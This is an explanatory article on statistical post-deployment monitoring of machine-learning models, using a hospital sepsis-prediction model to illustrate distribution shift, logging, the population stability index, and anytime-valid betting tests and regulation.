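# Statistical monitoring of deployed AI systems: testing whether a model's assumptions still hold, and what to do when they fail

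## What a deployed model takes for granted

Statistical monitoring of a deployed AI system means testing, while the system is in use, whether the conditions under which its developers validated it still hold. These systems use machine-learning models, which are functions fitted to past data that take an input (such as a patient's vital signs) and return an output (such as a probability of disease). Before release, developers measure how often the model errs on data that was not used to fit it. Patients and instruments keep changing after release, so the measured error rate can become out of date. Ordinary software monitoring catches crashes and slow responses, but it can miss a model that returns well-formed answers on time and is wrong far more often than it used to be. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of fault a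 silent failure.

In medicine, where silent failures can injure people, planned monitoring is rare. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. There is also little evidence that monitoring works in the field. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

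### From a validation score to a claim about future patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that damages the organs. For each hospital stay, the model decides whether to raise an alert. The hospital validates it on 1,000 past stays, 50 of them with sepsis. The model misses 20 of the 50 sepsis cases and raises false alerts on 80 of the other 950 stays, so 100 of its 1,000 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 10%.

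The numbers are invented, but those from real systems are similar. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a model from the medical records company Epic on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters, depending on the site. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the model correctly raised no alert for between 83% and 96% of patients without sepsis.

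The label of a case is its true outcome, here whether the patient developed sepsis. A loss scores one prediction against its label with a number, for instance 0 if the model was right and 1 if it was wrong. Risk is the expected loss, the average over all the cases that a given source of patients could produce. For input X, label Y, model f and loss ℓ, the risk is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Under the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

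The choice of loss determines what a monitor measures, and the wrong loss can make a useless rule look better than the model. A rule that never predicts sepsis would err in only 5% of the 1,000 stays, compared with 10% for the model. But if the hospital counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alert, the model does better, with an average loss of 0.28 per stay (20 × 10 + 80, divided by 1,000) compared with 0.50 for the never-sepsis rule.

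The probabilities behind the alerts are calibrated if, among patients given a 20% chance of sepsis, about 20% develop it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, which matters wherever staff read the probabilities themselves.

The hospital takes two steps to get from 100 errors in 1,000 past stays to a claim about next month's patients. First, it treats the 1,000 stays as a sample and estimates the underlying risk of error. The usual 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%, and more data would narrow it. Second, it assumes that next month's patients carry the same risk. No amount of validation data can support that assumption, because all of the data come from earlier stays.

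The usual justification for the second step assumes that old and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Many of the tests used in monitoring need only a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines data as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability, so that the order carries no information. Patients picked at random without replacement from a fixed list are exchangeable, though not independent. Successive readings from one patient are usually neither independent nor exchangeable. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 of them. A thousand scores may therefore come from only a dozen people, which is a good reason to count hospital stays rather than scores.

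### What has to stay the same

"The same distribution" covers several concrete requirements, and hospital data violate all of them. One requirement is that the mix of patients stays the same. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared three large intensive-care datasets and found that, between any two, 37% to 60% of 48 clinical measurements differed significantly on every summary statistic they checked. Models trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to another had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for models trained on all the local data. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.)

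The hospital also has to keep measuring inputs the same way. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model of intensive-care deaths whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched record software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently, although the patients had not changed.

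Labels must keep the same meaning too. The supplement also reports that new US billing codes raised recorded severe sepsis 2.8-fold, effectively overnight. A difference in labels lay behind a well-known dispute over the first version of Epic's model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, against the 0.76 to 0.83 that the developer had indicated, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The Michigan side did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The two had defined sepsis differently, Epic from billing codes and Michigan from clinical criteria, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A difference in how labels are defined can therefore explain part of what looks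 like a model failure.

Finally, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has to stay the same. Like the model's other assumptions, this one can fail simply because time passes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 admissions to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did in its own period. Performance can also hold steady, at least over short periods. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a sepsis model was deployed in five hospitals for three weeks, and its performance on 1,896 patients closely matched its pre-deployment results.

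### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that generated the reference data and the one that generates the deployment stream. The reference data are the validation stays, or stays from a later period that the hospital trusts, and the deployment stream is the sequence of new cases in order of arrival. The standard way to classify shifts is by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed.

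Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the hospital using the sepsis model may start to admit much older patients, while a patient of a given age and condition remains as likely to develop sepsis as before. The model's errors can still rise because it only approximates this relationship, and the approximation is worst where it had few training examples. A shift towards younger adults, whom the training data cover well, may do no damage. Prinster and colleagues use these two cases to distinguish shifts that need an alarm from shifts that do not.

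Under label shift, the outcome frequencies P(Y) change, but the distribution of features among patients with a given outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose a bad winter doubles the sepsis rate from 5% to 10%. The model still misses 40% of sepsis cases and still raises false alerts on about 8.4% of the other stays, so 1,000 stays now produce 40 misses and 76 false alerts. The error rate rises from 10% to 11.6%, while the weighted loss, which counts each miss tenfold, rises from 0.28 to 0.48. If the model's probabilities were calibrated before, they are now too low, and a patient scored at 20% has about a 35% chance of sepsis.

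Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), changes, so the same readings imply a different probability of the outcome. According to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, COVID-19 "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", and a Michigan hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020.

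These are idealised cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can change both how common a disease is and which symptoms it produces, which fits neither covariate nor label shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when old and new inputs do not cover the same range. For example, if the validation data included no patients over 90, there is no old relationship between inputs and outcomes for that group to compare with the new one.

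### Two hypotheses that can disagree

To test an assumption such as "our patients are still the same sort of patients", someone must first state it in a form that data could contradict. The conditions stated this way before deployment make up the model's acceptable regime. Statisticians write each condition as a null hypothesis, a claim they keep until the data contradict it strongly enough. They choose how strong the evidence must be to cap the chance of a false alarm.

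The no-change hypothesis is P₁ = P₀, where P₀ is the distribution of the reference data and P₁ is the distribution of the deployment stream. When cases arrive one at a time, the corresponding hypothesis is that they are exchangeable.

Under the tolerable-risk hypothesis, the data may change as long as the model does not get much worse: R₁ ≤ R₀ + ε. The tolerance ε is the increase in risk that the operator has decided in advance to accept. If the sepsis model's hospital sets it at two percentage points, an error rate of up to 12% is acceptable. A shift that pushes risk beyond the tolerance is harmful, and any other is benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is a covariate or label shift, and they test the idea on simulated and altered data. Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on the choice of loss. In the winter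 when the sepsis rate doubles, the error rate is 11.6%, which is within the tolerance, but risk measured by the weighted loss grows by 70%, which few hospitals would tolerate.

Dolin and colleagues test the two hypotheses separately, looking first for a change in the data and then, if they find one, for a loss of performance. A harmful shift always involves a change in the data, because the risk stays the same if the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels does. But the data can also change without hurting performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change after some delay, although the AUROC hardly moved.

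A test of the data can also find nothing while the model's error rate climbs. Labels arrive late, so the test often has to use inputs alone, and a pure concept shift does not change the inputs. Tests can also miss a shift when samples are small. With 500 images per group, the test used by Kore and colleagues never approached significance, even when they raised the share of male patients considerably. A nonsignificant result shows only that the data have not contradicted the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is true.

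Monitoring only the average risk can also miss harm to a subgroup. If the sepsis model improves for patients under 65 and gets worse for those over 65, the overall risk may stay within tolerance. A hospital that cares about this has to set a tolerance for each group.

The Michigan episode shows how hard it can be to tell the hypotheses apart afterwards. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. That is overwhelming evidence that something changed. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, the remaining patients were sicker, and an accurate model would produce more alerts for sicker patients. The study did not measure accuracy, so its counts cannot show whether risk had passed any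 tolerance.

### Working from outside the model

Both hypotheses concern inputs, outputs and labels, so a hospital can test them without knowing how the model works. Methods that don't require this knowledge are called model-agnostic. They are often the only option, since a model like Epic's is proprietary. They also still work when the model is replaced. Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression and its second a collection of decision trees, but a monitor that compares alerts with outcomes can work the same way for both.

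A rising error rate does not show whether the cause is a new virus or a faulty data feed, and Naveed and colleagues warn that monitoring only the model's outputs hides faults that began upstream. Input checks provide some of the missing diagnostic information, but none of them can show which internal features the model has started to misuse.

It is less clear whether monitoring a model's internal activity gives better warning than monitoring its outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, altered the internal activity of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor on the internal activity raised a needless alarm in all six trials, and a monitor on the outputs raised none. When the researchers degraded the images themselves, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of conditions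 and the output monitor in 52%. In those conditions, changes in the average output probability best predicted how much less accurate the probabilities became, while an internal signal best predicted how much ranking ability the classifiers lost. Both classifiers fell short of the study's own quality bar, so the percentages may not carry over to better models. Still, the results give little support to the idea that internal access is always worth having.

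Monitoring from outside has four parts that work in sequence. A record stores the inputs and score for each hospital stay, and the outcome once it is known. A test compares the record with a hypothesis fixed beforehand. An alarm goes off when the evidence crosses a threshold, and a fallback then replaces the model's normal operation with something more conservative, such as the simple clinical rules that hospitals used before. At Michigan, the alarm came from nurses who reported that there were too many alerts. The fallback was to pause the alerts, which happened between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

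## What logs record and what they leave undecided

A log is a file of entries that a system writes automatically as it runs. Every test of a deployed model uses stored data, so a poor log limits every later test. For the sepsis model, a good log has one entry per prediction, with enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the system to find out a year later what the model received, what it returned and what happened to the patient.

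### One entry, field by field

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Stay 48213, prediction 17 | Joins the prediction to the later outcome and to records in other systems |
| Time | Data read 14:00, score returned 14:01 | Puts cases in order of arrival |
| Input | Heart rate 118, temperature 38.4 °C, lactate missing | Exposes changes in patients or in measurement |
| Output and confidence | Probability of sepsis 0.23 | Allows checks of calibration and of other alert cut-offs |
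| Decision | No alert (cut-off 0.30) | Separates the model's estimate from the hospital's rule |
| Versions | Model 2.1, data pipeline 5.4 | Separates a software update from a change in patients |
| Staff response | Antibiotics at 15:10 | Helps to interpret the outcome |
| Outcome | Sepsis on day 3, clinical definition, entered on day 9 | Supplies the label |

Some of these fields are easy to get wrong. The input field has to contain what the model received, including any missing values. If a laboratory corrects a result the next day, the correction should go in a new field, because overwriting the old value would make the model's score impossible to explain. Naveed and colleagues list such retroactive changes among the unsolved problems of monitoring. The log also needs to record how the outcome was defined, since billing codes and clinical criteria can identify different patients as having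 sepsis.

The staff response matters because it can change the outcome used to judge the alert. If doctors give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct alert goes into the log as a false one. Recording the treatment doesn't solve this, but it lets an analyst find the affected cases.

The log also has to cover the stays that triggered no alert. A hospital that stores only alerts can count the false ones but not the cases it missed. If storage is short, it can keep a random sample of the stays without alerts, as long as it records the sampling rate.

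The most familiar use of a log is to reconstruct what happened. When a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, investigators can use the log entry to tell whether the model scored the patient too low or never received the lactate result. Auditors use the same entries to check people's conduct, such as whether someone changed the alert cut-off without approval. Statistical tests require many entries in chronological order, and engineers can replay old entries through a new monitor before they rely on it.

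The fields are rarely stored in one place. A hospital may hold the inputs in its patient records and the outcomes in its billing system, while the vendor holds the scores. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. This March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. As a remedy, Naveed and colleagues propose a shared identifier that follows each request through every component. It would also help identify which component caused a fault, the difficulty their sources report most often.

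A complete log is also a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that, with AI agents, timestamps and activity details can identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing. The dates and details of a hospital stay can identify a patient in the same way. The key that makes a log useful for testing also links a medical history to a person, so the hospital has to restrict access to it.

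### From a chart to a test

Most teams view a log through a dashboard, a screen of charts that updates as entries arrive. Suppose the hospital charts the weekly share of stays that trigger an alert. In validation the share was 11% (30 correct alerts and 80 false ones in 1,000 stays). One week, 30 of 200 stays trigger an alert, which is 15%. Even if nothing has changed and the stays are independent, a count of 30 or more will occur in about one week in twenty, so staff with an accurate chart still have to guess whether to act.

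To turn the chart into a monitor, the hospital has to make four decisions:

- The hypothesis could be the tolerable-risk one, an error rate of at most 12%. An alert share of 15% doesn't contradict it, because the patients may simply be sicker.
- The false-alarm rate is how often the hospital will accept an alarm when the hypothesis is true.
- The stopping rule fixes when to look and how much evidence is enough. A test designed for one look will raise more false alarms than promised if staff rerun it every week.
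- The action is what happens after an alarm, and it needs a named person with the authority to take it.

All of these depend on the consequences of a missed case, how many false alarms staff will tolerate, and what the hospital can fall back on, so even a complete log is not enough to determine them.

### The population stability index

A dashboard can show a number with an official-looking alert level but no false-alarm rate. One example is the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a new sample has moved from a reference sample. Banks use it widely to monitor credit-scoring models.

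To calculate it for the sepsis model, the hospital sorts the reference stays by score and cuts them into ten bins, each with 10% of the stays. It then finds the share of new stays that falls into each bin. If pⱼ is the reference share of bin j and qⱼ is the new share, then

PSI = Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ) × ln(qⱼ / pⱼ).

A bin whose share stays the same adds nothing. One that grows from 10% to 15% adds 0.05 × ln 1.5, or about 0.02.

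Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the population stability index and its customary thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. A value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a value above 0.25 means the model may need rebuilding. These thresholds offer some guidance on what to do, though it is vague, but Yurdakul (2018) pointed out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that they are not linked to error rates.

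Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so the index is above zero even when nothing has changed. How far above depends on the sample sizes. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, restates a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n reference cases, m new cases, r bins and no shift, the index behaves approximately like

(1/n + 1/m) × χ²ᵣ₋₁,

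where χ²ᵣ₋₁ is a chi-squared variable with r − 1 degrees of freedom. The reason is that when q is close to p, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p. Each term of the index then becomes (q − p)²/p, which is the building block of the ordinary chi-squared test. Ten bins give 9 degrees of freedom because the shares must add up to 100%, so nine of them determine the tenth.

A chi-squared variable with 9 degrees of freedom averages 9. With 200 cases in each sample the multiplier is 1/200 + 1/200 = 0.01, so the index averages 0.09 when nothing at all has happened. It passes 0.1 whenever the chi-squared variable passes 10, which has a probability of 35%. The same arithmetic for other sample sizes gives:

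| Cases in each sample | Average index, no shift | Chance of passing 0.1, no shift | Level with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.338 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
| 400 | 0.045 | 1.8% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.034 |
| 20,000 | 0.0009 | practically zero | 0.0017 |

The formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as the number of cases per bin falls. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) checked it by simulation in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*. With 200 cases per sample, a test set to give 5% false alarms gave up to 6.1%, a small error compared with the gap between 5% and 35%. They recommend at least 400 cases in the smaller sample.

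*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that the alarm threshold needed for a fixed false-alarm rate rises with the number of bins. Under the formula, a hospital that used twenty bins instead of ten would see an average index of 0.19 between two samples of 200 from an unchanged population.

The customary level is sometimes about right. If the sepsis model's hospital compares one week's 200 new stays with its 1,000 validation stays, the level that gives 5% false alarms is 0.102. This match is a coincidence of the two sample sizes, and it does not hold if the hospital compares a month of stays instead.

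In large samples, the index can miss important shifts. In the bad winter, the sepsis rate doubles from 5% to 10% and the weighted loss rises by 70%, but the share of stays with an alert only goes from 11% to about 13.6%. With two bins, alert and no alert, the index is 0.006. Even if the hospital computed it directly on the outcomes, it would be only 0.04. The dashboard would stay green however many patients arrived. Yet with 20,000 stays in each sample, a chi-squared test on the alert shares would strongly reject the hypothesis of no change. Potgieter and colleagues describe the same pattern in banking. In a portfolio of under 100 borrowers, one borrower changing category can push the index past its limits. In a portfolio of over a million, large movements can go unnoticed.

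Replacing 0.1 with the level in the last column of the table fixes the false-alarm rate. But at 20,000 cases per sample that level is 0.0017, and the hospital would get alarms for shifts too small to affect anyone. Potgieter and colleagues avoid this by testing whether any category's share has moved by more than an amount δ that the user chooses in advance, rather than whether the two populations are identical. The alarm level then depends on both δ and the sample size. δ is similar to the tolerance on risk, but it limits how far the data may move, and a small movement can still do harm.

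A calibrated level also has to match how the team calculated the index. A simpler formula treats the reference shares as exactly known and uses 1/m as the multiplier. Ba shows that applying this formula to two samples of equal size, with five bins, raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 32%.

When a test on the index detects no shift, Ba advises users to work out the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a shift of the size they care about, and to draw no conclusion if the power is below 80%. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations of credit-default models, a calibrated test on the index had a power of 32% with 200 cases per sample. Such a test misses about two-thirds of shifts, so a negative result is little evidence that nothing has changed.

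### Where current practice stops

The stability index is one tool among many, but the review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that its weaknesses are common. They collected 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from the grey literature (such as tool websites and preprints), and sorted the techniques into six stages:

1. Define: choose the measures, baselines and thresholds.
2. Observe: collect the data.
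3. Detect: turn the data into possible findings.
4. Notify: pass the findings to people.
5. Analyze: look for the cause.
6. Respond: change the system.

Setting predefined thresholds is one of the most widely covered techniques, and in the Detect stage, threshold checks work with a wider range of signals than any other method. Statistical tests also appear, and they overlap with threshold checks because every test ends by comparing a number with a threshold. The important question is whether anyone knows how often the threshold will be crossed by chance. Fifteen sources report problems with alert quality or threshold settings, including false alarms so frequent that engineers stop paying attention.

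Coverage is thinner for the steps that follow an alarm. The review found two main kinds of automated response: blocking or masking unacceptable output, which mostly concerns generative AI, and retraining the model. Neither helps a hospital much when its sepsis model first goes wrong. Retraining takes time and fresh labels, and if the cause is a faulty data feed, it would fit the model to faulty data. The review's own proposals, such as switching to a fallback model or isolating a data source, are closer to what the hospital needs.

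Concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, is one of the most dangerous kinds of shift, but only two of the 94 sources monitor it. Shifts in the inputs and in the model's outputs get far more attention, probably because a team can measure them without labels.

Little of this has been publicly tested. Forty-five sources present an approach or a tool without formally evaluating it, and 42 of those are grey literature. Another 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine have evidence from live production. These counts cover only published work, and 39 of the 94 sources are tool websites. A hospital or bank may monitor its models carefully without ever writing about it. But a buyer looking for evidence that a product catches real failures will mostly find claims that haven't been formally evaluated.

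At the NIST workshops, people who do the monitoring raised questions that match the decisions a dashboard leaves open: the hypothesis, the error rates, when to look, and how to act. One attendee asked, "Were performance baselines established?", and others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. An attendee complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Attendees also found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and who would have the power to act on it.

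Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what attendees said, mainly about generative AI, so their report shows which problems practitioners recognise but not how common they are. It documents the lack of a standard and repeated requests for guidance, but does not set a standard itself.

### The case for tests and the case for simple limits

In their position paper, Dolin and colleagues argue for replacing this kind of practice with hypothesis tests. They describe current clinical monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. By their definition, a valid method has explicit error rates, relies on assumptions fixed beforehand, and gives the same result to anyone who repeats the analysis. They argue that regulators need these properties too. An inspector can check little if a hospital reports "the index was 0.12 and we judged it acceptable", but can rerun the whole decision if given a hypothesis,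 a false-alarm rate and a log.

Much of this is persuasive, particularly the point about reproducibility, but the data are a weak spot. A test of the error rate needs labels, and Dolin and colleagues say that labels after deployment are often late, costly or missing. They call for methods that need fewer labels. A test's guarantee also holds only under its assumptions, which hospital data can violate, for example when the same patient returns several times. They also argue for a standard without showing that hospitals that run formal tests catch more failures, though so few live evaluations exist that this evidence would be hard to find for any method.

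Simple limits cost almost nothing to run, and a nurse or manager can understand "alert if more than 20% of lactate results are missing" without statistical training. This matters because, as Rao and colleagues report, organisations struggle to pay for monitoring and to hire people who can do it. For a hospital with no monitoring plan, a few sensible limits would be a large improvement.

Simple limits are also good enough for gross faults. If a broken interface raises the share of missing lactate results from 5% to 60%, any reasonable limit will catch it within a day, and calculating a false-alarm rate would add nothing. The same is true if temperatures in Fahrenheit arrive in a Celsius field. Even the stability index would have risen just above its customary level at the start of the pandemic, when the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% across 24 US hospitals. With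 two bins, the index would have been about 0.12.

Fixed limits fail when chance moves a number about as much as a real failure would. For example, if the error rate rises from 10% to 13% in a week of 200 stays, the hospital sees 26 errors instead of 20, which often happens by chance. The hospital needs a test here, and the work of calibrating one is a weak reason not to do it, since the stability index requires only a single multiplication. The hospital could sensibly use fixed limits for data feeds and impossible values, and formal tests for slow changes in patients and performance.

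### Duties to keep records and duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats recording and monitoring as separate duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that would normally include a sepsis model regulated as a medical device. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and follow the system's operation, but the article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for statistical purposes, because a hospital that deletes entries after six months cannot compare one winter with the last.

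Article 72 goes further by requiring the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and this figure could serve as a baseline. Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must monitor the system in line with those instructions and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. The Act does not specify how much evidence should trigger a suspension.

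The Act as adopted set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone planning around these dates needs the current consolidated text.

In the United States, manufacturers' firmest duty is to report incidents. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and about certain malfunctions. A silent failure can go unreported. If a model starts to miss a few more sepsis cases each month, the resulting deaths look like any other deaths from sepsis, and people may not connect them with the software.

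The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers monitor performance after release and describe their monitoring plans when they apply to market a device. Such guidance is not binding, although the agency can order surveillance of particular devices. Neither the EU articles nor the draft guidance sets a false-alarm rate, so the manufacturer and the hospital choose it.

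## Tests that stay valid when checked continuously

A test's 1% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. Suppose the sepsis model's hospital tests each day's cases at the 1% level and nothing ever changes. If the days are independent, the chance of a full year without a false alarm is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%, which leaves a 97% chance of at least one. If the hospital tested each of 14 inputs daily, it would run 5,110 tests a year and could expect about 51 false alarms.

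### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Analysts often rerun a test on all the data so far instead of testing each day's data separately. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly, but they still build up. In a stream of independent cases, the gap between the running average and the true average, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Anyone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant at the 5% level will therefore eventually get one. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, trace complaints about this habit, known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion", back to 1940, when Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before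 deciding whether to collect more data.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show the effect in a simulation. They drew up to 1,000 yes-or-no observations with a true average of 0.6 and calculated a lower confidence bound in two ways, with the usual normal approximation and with a method based on betting. Each bound should exceed 0.6 at most 10% of the time. When they calculated each bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, both met this limit. They then recalculated the bounds as data arrived and counted a run as a failure if the bound ever exceeded 0.6. Over 1,000 runs, the failure rate of the normal bound quickly passed 10%, while that of the betting bound stayed below it.

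Tools in everyday use have the same fault. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared monitors for pipelines in which one language model grades the output of another. A rolling z-test, which the study calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from a second. A betting-based test did so on 3%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that ADWIN, a popular drift detector that adjusts the length of its own data window, guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm within one window but not over the whole stream.

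The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the looks. For a monitor with no planned end, the shares have to add up to the permitted 10% over infinitely many looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways to divide it, with one look after every 25 observations. One halves the share at each look, and the other makes the share of look i proportional to 1/i². After 1,000 observations, an uncorrected bound is about 0.02 below the sample average, the 1/i² bound about 0.06 below, and the halving bound about 0.11 below. The halving bound hardly improves after that, because its shares shrink so fast that they cancel the benefit of more data. The monitor can only detect changes larger than the gap between the bound and the average, so a wide gap means low power.

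The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between looks. The 40th look shares 975 of its 1,000 observations with the 39th, yet Bonferroni counts both as if they were separate chances of error. The betting bound was tighter than both corrected versions at every sample size in the simulation. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar loss of sensitivity for common drift detectors over 30 simulated days, but this evidence is weak because Singh ran each setting only five times and the detailed tables list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction.

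### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

The betting method replaces a series of separate tests with one running score, the wealth of an imaginary gambler. To test the hypothesis that the sepsis model errs on at most 10% of cases, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each outcome is known, that the model will err. The gambler's wealth doubles each time the model errs and falls to 8/9 of its previous value each time the model is right.

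At an error rate of exactly 10% the game is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. At any lower error rate the gambler loses on average. So if the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and a large gain is evidence against it. Three errors in ten cases would multiply the gambler's money by 2³ × (8/9)⁷, or about 3.5. Two errors in twenty cases would multiply it by about 0.48.

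The two multipliers come from a guess that the real error rate is 20%. An error is twice as likely at 20% as at 10%, and a correct case is 80/90 = 8/9 as likely. Each multiplier is called a likelihood ratio. According to Ramdas and colleagues, if the guess is right, no other bet makes the expected logarithm of wealth grow faster.

The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running score that is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop. This last condition makes the score anytime-valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds however often and whenever staff check it. They can check it hourly, skip a holiday, or continue for another month because the result looks interesting. The gambler may change the bet from one case to the next based on past cases, but must choose each bet before seeing the outcome it concerns.

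The cases don't have to be independent either. The gambler still can't expect to profit as long as each case has at most a 10% chance of an error given everything that came before it. This condition is stricter than requiring an average error rate of 10%. If the model misjudges one patient, it will probably misjudge the same patient at the next admission, and a gambler who noticed the pattern could make money even though the overall error rate was 10%. A hospital with many returning patients could count only each patient's first stay. Testing other hypotheses requires different bets, such as those Prinster and colleagues use to test exchangeability, which are placed on conformal p-values that rank how strange each new case looks.

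### Ville's inequality

The threshold for an alarm comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If Wₜ is the wealth after t cases and the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

The test therefore raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm and 20 for a 5% chance.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops as soon as wealth reaches 100 and otherwise plays until case n, where n is fixed in advance. Stopping early cannot turn an unprofitable game into a profitable one, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Let q be the chance that wealth reaches 100 by case n. Those runs end with at least 100, and no run ends below zero, so the expected final wealth is at least 100q. Therefore 100q ≤ 1, so q is at most 1%. This holds for every n, so the bound covers the whole life of the monitor.

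The inequality's bound on false alarms is slightly loose. In the sepsis bet, wealth can cross 100 only by doubling, so it lands between 100 and 200. By the same arithmetic, the true chance of a false alarm is between 0.5% and 1% when the error rate is exactly 10%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use a lower threshold to make the bound tighter. Users can lower the threshold further if they commit to a last case, after which the guarantee may no longer hold.

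### How many cases a real change takes

Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, which adds to or subtracts from its natural logarithm. The average change in log wealth per case determines how long detection takes. An error adds ln 2 = 0.693, and a correct case subtracts 0.118. If the true error rate is 20%, the average change is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044. To reach a wealth of 100, or a log wealth of 4.6, the gambler needs about 4.6/0.044, or 104 cases. For a hospital with 200 stays a week, that is about four days' worth of cases with known outcomes.

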